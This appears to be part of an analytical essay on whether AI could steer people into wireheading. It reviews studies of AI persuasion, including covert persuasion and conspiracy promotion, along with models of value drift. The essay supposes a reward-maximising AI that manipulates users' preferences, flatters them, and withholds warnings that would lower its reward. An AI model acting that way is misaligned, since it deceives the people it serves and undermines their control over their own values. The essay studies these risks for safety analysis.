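In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of AI use by blocking more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users. The block lasted two weeks for one group and one day for the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also met more people in person, and was still less lonely two weeks after the block ended. Mood and broader wellbeing didn't change.

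Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so a wish for companionship doesn't explain the result. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. Even so, people who used ChatGPT every day were slightly less lonely without it, and a company that measured its success by daily use would have missed this.

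### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

An AI that could easily talk people into new preferences wouldn't need surgery to change them. AI is already more persuasive in conversation than the best humans researchers have tested. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with world championship debaters and professional canvassers, among others, across 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as the canvassers did. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length.

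AI can also persuade people of false things and gain their approval in the process, like the AI that showed Bob conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the AI was told to promote the theory, it raised belief in it. People rated this AI as more informative than other participants rated an AI that argued against the theory, and they came away with more trust in AI. But later corrections reversed the change in belief, and telling the AI to stick to accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

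Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. In most persuasion experiments, researchers instead pay people to discuss a chosen topic. Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

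| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount said about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

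The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation prompts to create more opportunities. This is only part of the explanation, because even the people it did reach shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the assistant more than twice as many opportunities were no more persuaded than the rest.

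People in the hidden persuasion group found the assistant more biased and were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it, although the differences were small.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that the strong effects found in experiments haven't appeared in the outside world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can buy the technology. The lack of visible cases is weak evidence, because successful hidden persuasion would be hard to see, but the experiment by Velez and colleagues supports his argument.

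However, a shortage of openings is mainly a problem for an AI that has to change the subject. Alice asks her assistant about food every day, so it would have enough openings to wear down her wish to eat well. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which for some of them was secretly biased in favour of social media. That changed attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. The initial change was five times as large as the change from eight weeks of hints about basic income.

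### From chatbots to more powerful systems

The evidence from real users supports a limited version of premise 2. People found Kirk and colleagues' warm AIs more engaging but no more helpful, so warmth raised ratings without making the AIs more helpful. But most of the extra appeal was gone after a month, and people liked the warmest version less than a moderately warm one. Warmth therefore doesn't give the constant returns that let manipulation take over in the budget example.

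Premise 3 has less support, because the evidence would have to show people who have changed and are content with the change. Kirk and colleagues' participants came to want AI companionship more as they enjoyed it less, which would count as progress only if the AI were scored on how much people wanted its companionship. The clearest cases of people approving after being harmed are the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs, but they had approved of a mistake rather than a change in what they wanted.

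In their weekly surveys, Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of hidden persuasion was growing, so it would be a mistake to project these effects forward in a straight line. If hidden persuasion did keep adding 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, it would take about a year and eight months to match the effect of one open conversation.

A more powerful AI might do much better, mainly by learning from the changes it produces in people rather than by being more eloquent. Velez and colleagues' assistant followed a fixed instruction, and Kirk and colleagues' AIs had a fixed level of warmth. Nobody trained either system on how it changed people. An AI trained that way could try thousands of approaches and keep whichever worked on each person, as Williams and colleagues' model did with its simulated users. The decisive experiment would be to train an AI on real people's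 satisfaction for months and track what they came to want. Williams and colleagues say that even a basic version with real users would be very costly and might be unethical.

Some limits on AI persuasion may also remain even as AI becomes more intelligent. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, its influence depends on how much people are willing to read, and people who feel manipulated can end the conversation. An AI would have to persuade anyone who was free to refuse wireheading, and eight weeks of hints barely changed people's views on a cash benefit that few of them felt strongly about. An AI that could operate on people without their consent would not need to persuade them, and chatbot trials provide almost no evidence about how those people would feel afterwards.

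## Whether repeated preference change ends in wireheading

Small changes made by persuasion could add up to a large one if each made the next easier to accept. The person might approve of each step when it came, even though they would have rejected the final result at the start. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with a story about Gandhi in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*.

### Gandhi and the pills

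In a thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But he accepts a million dollars for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity. After he takes the pill, he gets the same offer again.

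The original Gandhi might decide, after careful thought, to stop at five pills. But the Gandhi who then decides whether to take a sixth has 95% of the original reluctance to kill. He cares slightly less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90%. At 90%, he would be comfortable at 85%, and so on until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit to a limit before he takes any pills. He could swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. The exact number is arbitrary, but the fence works if Gandhi believes that once he crosses it he will have nowhere else to stop.

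Wireheading could involve a similar series of choices. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to civilisation, imagines brain implants made of tiny robots that users can move around. He expects users to move them closer and closer to the reward pathways.

The slide depends on each Gandhi failing to look ahead. Suppose instead that each Gandhi wants the money, refuses to end up more than 5 points below his present level, and correctly predicts what his later selves will do. A Gandhi at 5 would take all the remaining pills, because 0 is only 5 points away. A Gandhi at 6 would refuse, because one pill would take him to 5 and from there to 0. Any Gandhi between 7 and 11 can therefore safely continue to 6 and stop there. A Gandhi at 12 would refuse, because one pill would lead him down to 6. By the same reasoning, every multiple of 6 is a stopping point, so the original Gandhi, who starts at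 100, takes four pills and stops at 96 without swearing an oath.

This protection is fragile, because if the Gandhi at 96 wrongly believes that one more pill will be his last, he will end up at 90 or lower.

### Whether small changes add up

A slide into wireheading also requires the preference changes to last. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, three-quarters of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary. Those who had talked to an AI then gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After one more task without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

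Changes that fade this quickly can't accumulate much. Suppose each conversation shifts someone's values by 0.4 standard deviations, and nine-tenths of the total shift fades before the next conversation. The shift never exceeds 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, however many conversations follow. If only a tenth fades each time, the limit is 4 standard deviations, an enormous change. Rahman and colleagues tested a single conversation, so we can't tell from their results which figure is closer for someone who talks to an AI every day. They did find that all three AIs moved people in nearly the same direction, which matters in the long run because shifts in random directions tend to cancel out.

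Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, described how a person's preferences could change step by step when an AI revises them. He was criticising coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), a man wants to be more altruistic, and successive versions of him extend their concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things and eventually to everything.

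Yudkowsky imagined showing the sequence of preference changes to a young AI as an example of what to avoid, and the AI asking him which step to forbid and what general rule forbids it. Readers disagreed about the answer. One commenter chose the first step, another chose the last, and a third suggested allowing only two or three steps between a person and their revised values. Lukas Gloor pointed out that the original self may be a poor judge of which changes to allow, like an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because women might be next.

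A slide may also be hard to detect in testing. A commenter on *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* (2026) observes that some faulty ways of revising values go wrong within a round or two, so short trials catch them. Others lead to thousands of small, reasonable trade-offs that gradually turn someone into a psychopath, and only a long trial would reveal them.

None of these slides ends in wireheading. Gandhi becomes a murderer, and the altruist comes to value everything. Small steps can explain how people reach a life they would once have rejected, but which life they reach depends on what is pushing them. The convergence claim therefore holds only if something steadily pushes people towards easy satisfaction. That push might come from people themselves or from an AI.

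### The dispute over heroin

Two commenters on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, LauraABJ and mattnewport, disagreed about whether people would supply that push themselves. LauraABJ had a friend who had been addicted to heroin. When mattnewport asked why the friend had quit, she answered that he had run out of money and nearly died, that his mother had intervened, and that he had spent time in an institution and taken naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids. She thought many others never quit. mattnewport replied that many addicts do recover, and that some keep up a habit without their whole lives collapsing.

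LauraABJ expected future technology to change what people want far more thoroughly than heroin does. She accepted that most people, with their present preferences, might never try it, just as most have never tried heroin. But she thought that if people kept altering their preferences, they would eventually slide into wireheading "since, well, it's easy".

mattnewport expected people to move their preferences *away* from wireheading. He had seen far more books about dieting and managing money than about learning to be satisfied with being fat or poor, which suggested to him that people want changes that serve their long-term interests. The popularity of drugs that suppress appetite supports his view. He was disturbed only by the idea of an AI changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

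His evidence comes from a world where indulgence has bad consequences. People diet partly because overeating makes them ill, and they save because they will need the money. If an AI removed those consequences, people would have fewer reasons to resist. Most of what made LauraABJ's friend quit would also disappear if an AI kept wireheaded people healthy, housed and supplied. The naltrexone supports mattnewport's view, since it shows that technology can also help people escape an unwanted desire.

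Brian Tomasik offers a more general reason why wireheading may be uncommon. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he argues that most creatures are either too simple to know how to fake their rewards or clever enough to see that doing so would defeat their present goals. He calls his argument speculative and says that experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong.

He illustrates human goals with a formula in which a person's own happiness has a weight of 1. Two children and a brother each have a weight of 0.5, a spouse 0.3 and a best friend 0.1, so other people's happiness has a total weight of 1.9. If wireheading would raise the person's own happiness by 5 points and lower everyone else's by 3, the result is 5 − 1.9 × 3 = −0.7, and the person refuses. If an AI looked after the others so well that each of them lost only 1 point, the result would be +3.1 and the person would accept, even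 though nobody's values had changed.

Tomasik's argument is strongest against a single large change. Each of Gandhi's pills is only slightly bad by the values he holds when he takes it, so judging each change beforehand doesn't protect him unless he also predicts where the series will end.

Turchin cites Tomasik for the claim that humanity as a whole is moving towards global wireheading. Tomasik actually reports a friend's milder remark that junk food, films and video games were taking society "somewhat in the direction of wireheading".

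### How many people would stay

Premise 4 is that people who have changed do not change back. The blog post *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox* describes an extreme version, in which intelligent beings retreat into virtual worlds and keep reprogramming their goals until there is zero chance that they will ever want to leave. A simple model shows how much the outcome depends on that chance being exactly zero.

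Suppose that each year a share *a* of the people outside wireheading enters it, and a share *b* of the wireheaded people leaves. The wireheaded share of the population stops changing when the number entering equals the number leaving, which happens at

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The table assumes that 1% of the people outside enter each year, starting from nobody.

| Share of wireheaded people leaving each year | Wireheaded after 50 years | After 200 years | In the long run |
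|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 32% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 81% | 91% |
| 0% | 39% | 87% | 100% |

If nobody leaves, half the population is wireheaded after about 69 years, even though 99% of those not yet wireheaded refuse each year. The last two rows are almost identical after 50 years, so anyone watching this society would take a long time to discover whether wireheading was an absorbing state.

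The model so far leaves out births and deaths. Suppose 1.25% of people die each year, which implies an average life of 80 years, and are replaced by babies who are not wireheaded. The long-run share of wireheaded people becomes *a* / (*a* + *b* + 1.25%). With no voluntary exits, it is 44% instead of 100%. Wireheading could therefore be permanent for everyone who enters it without ever spreading to the whole population. But an AI that maximises happiness would have a reason to keep wireheaded people alive much longer, which would push the share back towards 100%.

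Some people might always refuse to be wireheaded. If 20% of the population refuses, the wireheaded share can't exceed 80%. Refusers could also come to outnumber everyone else by having more children. A group that starts at 5% of the population and grows 1% a year faster than the rest would make up half of it after about 296 years. This assumes that their children also refuse. If 1% of the group joined the rest of the population each year, its growth advantage would disappear.

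The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, predicts this kind of takeover. He suggests that we have not met intelligent aliens because most of them became absorbed in virtual entertainment and slowly died out. Technology can produce the feelings that used to come with surviving and reproducing without helping anyone do either, and he thinks it develops faster than people's resistance to it. But personality is partly inherited, so families with more self-control might last longer and pass it on. He expects religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerist activists to eventually replace everyone else.

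Miller's essay is a short provocation with little data. Evolution is also slow compared with technology. Turchin agrees that natural selection would probably favour people who resist, but asks whether humanity has enough time for that.

Turchin and a coauthor consider it very unlikely that wireheading alone would make humanity extinct, partly because it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at once. They are more worried that it could help cause a collapse by lowering birth rates, killing users and drawing people away from work. Past addictions did serious damage but never threatened civilisation, because they either spread slowly enough for society to respond or affected only a small part of the population. A more dangerous form would be easy to obtain, seem harmless at first, encourage users to share it and spread widely before anyone noticed the long-term damage.

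Without an AI, widespread wireheading might not last, because a wireheaded population wouldn't grow food or repair the equipment. Turchin describes a 1976 experiment in which most monkeys with almost unlimited access to cocaine or amphetamines died within five days. He thinks people would avoid electrodes they expected to kill them, but that some might choose constant bliss if they were sure of food and care. An AI could provide both, so people would start wireheading at a higher rate, and the main forces that might end it would be gone.

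### Other places to end up

Wireheading isn't the only outcome that could last.

| End state | What might lead to it | What might end it |
|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Easy pleasures, or an AI that maximises living people's satisfaction | Equipment failure, rescue by outsiders, or an exit that people still want to use |
| Present values frozen in place | An AI that judges the future by today's preferences | Someone replacing the AI's goal |
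| Replacement by minds that are cheaper to satisfy | An AI that counts any mind's satisfaction | Nothing that would bring the original people back |
| A chosen mixture of real and virtual life | Wireheading with scheduled exits | People gradually lengthening their stays |
| Stable refusal | Firm values, binding promises or larger families | Children who don't share the refusal |

Replacement is a particular problem for the convergence claim. Suppose that it takes 100 units of resources to keep a wireheaded human alive and one unit to run an equally satisfied digital mind. An AI that counted both equally could produce 100 times as much satisfaction by replacing the human with 100 digital minds. A population of wireheaded people would then be at most a temporary stage.

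Alternating between wireheading and ordinary life is more appealing. A commenter called Blueberry, who saw nothing wrong with wireheading if it did no harm, suggested doing it for a year and setting your brain to turn it off for the next. If everyone did this on staggered schedules, half the population would be wireheaded at any time. The automatic shutdown works like the friend who guards Gandhi's possessions, since it doesn't need the wireheaded person's permission. But someone who enjoyed each wireheaded year more than the last might use a year off to reprogram the shutdown.

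People could keep refusing wireheading if an AI served only their present preferences and, as a commenter called Kutta noted, they preferred not to have those preferences adjusted.

Armstrong argued that if people start with very different values and repeated revision brings them all to one of a handful of outcomes, the process influences the result more than their starting values do. He took this as a sign that the process is flawed. A commenter called gjm disagreed, because there may be far fewer satisfactory end states than starting points. So if everyone ended up wireheaded, that alone would not show whether wireheading was good for them or the AI had steered them into it.

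### What an AI adds

People's values might drift even if nobody were steering them. A simple model of this drift is a line of 100 steps, with permanent refusal at one end and permanent wireheading at the other. Someone starts 30 steps from refusal and 70 from wireheading, and moves one step each month until they reach an end.

| Chance that each step is towards wireheading | Chance of ending in wireheading | Average time to reach either end |
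|---|---|---|
| 40% | almost 0% | 12.5 years |
| 48% | 0.3% | 62 years |
| 50% | 30% | 175 years |
| 52% | 91% | 127 years |
| 60% | almost 100% | 29 years |

With no push in either direction, most people would die before reaching either end. A push of two percentage points towards wireheading raises the chance of ending there from 30% to 91%, and the same push in the other direction lowers it to 0.3%. An AI that talked to someone every day could have a large effect through a bias too small to notice in any one conversation. (The model assumes that steps don't fade, and the value shifts that Rahman and colleagues measured mostly did.)

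An AI could thus push people away from wireheading as easily as towards it. But pushing someone into permanent refusal is different from keeping their values steady. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the effect of an assistant that pulls its user towards the values it has learned from them. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, the model for one user is

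change in *V* = α·(*M* − *V*) + *w*·(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ·(*V* − *M*)

*V* is the user's values, *M* is the assistant's picture of those values, and *E* is the values that best fit the user's surroundings. α is the assistant's influence, *w* is the influence of the surroundings, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture.

If the surroundings change at a constant speed, the user lags behind by (α + λ)/(λ*w*) times the change per step. At the usual settings of α = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change, users adapted quickly if their assistants had little influence, but those with highly influential assistants did not adapt and kept using them heavily.

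Tomašev and colleagues treat this lag as a harm because their model assumes that people do better when their values fit their surroundings. If the surroundings were drawing people into wireheading, the lag would protect them, but only temporarily. Suppose *E* stays fixed at 1, representing approval of wireheading, and the user starts at 0. The user still ends up at 1, because the assistant keeps updating its picture of the user and follows them there. If the assistant never updates (λ = 0), the user stops at *w*/(α + *w*), a third of the way. But then the assistant also holds back changes that the user has good reasons to make, which is the reward lock-in described earlier.

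Flattery makes such an assistant harder to escape. In the model, people rely on an assistant less as its picture of them becomes outdated, but flattery hides the mismatch, so they keep trusting it.

An AI could help people avoid drifting into wireheading, without preventing their values from changing, by giving them the foresight that leads Gandhi to stop at 96. Suppose the novelist is considering a mild implant that improves her mood. If most people who accepted it were fully wireheaded ten years later, the AI could tell her so before she decided. It could also enforce a limit she had set for herself, and let her change it only after a long period without the implant.

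An AI that maximises real-time reward would have little reason to do any of this. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, it scores higher in the long run by changing the novelist, and a warning about what the first implant would lead to might make her refuse the implant.
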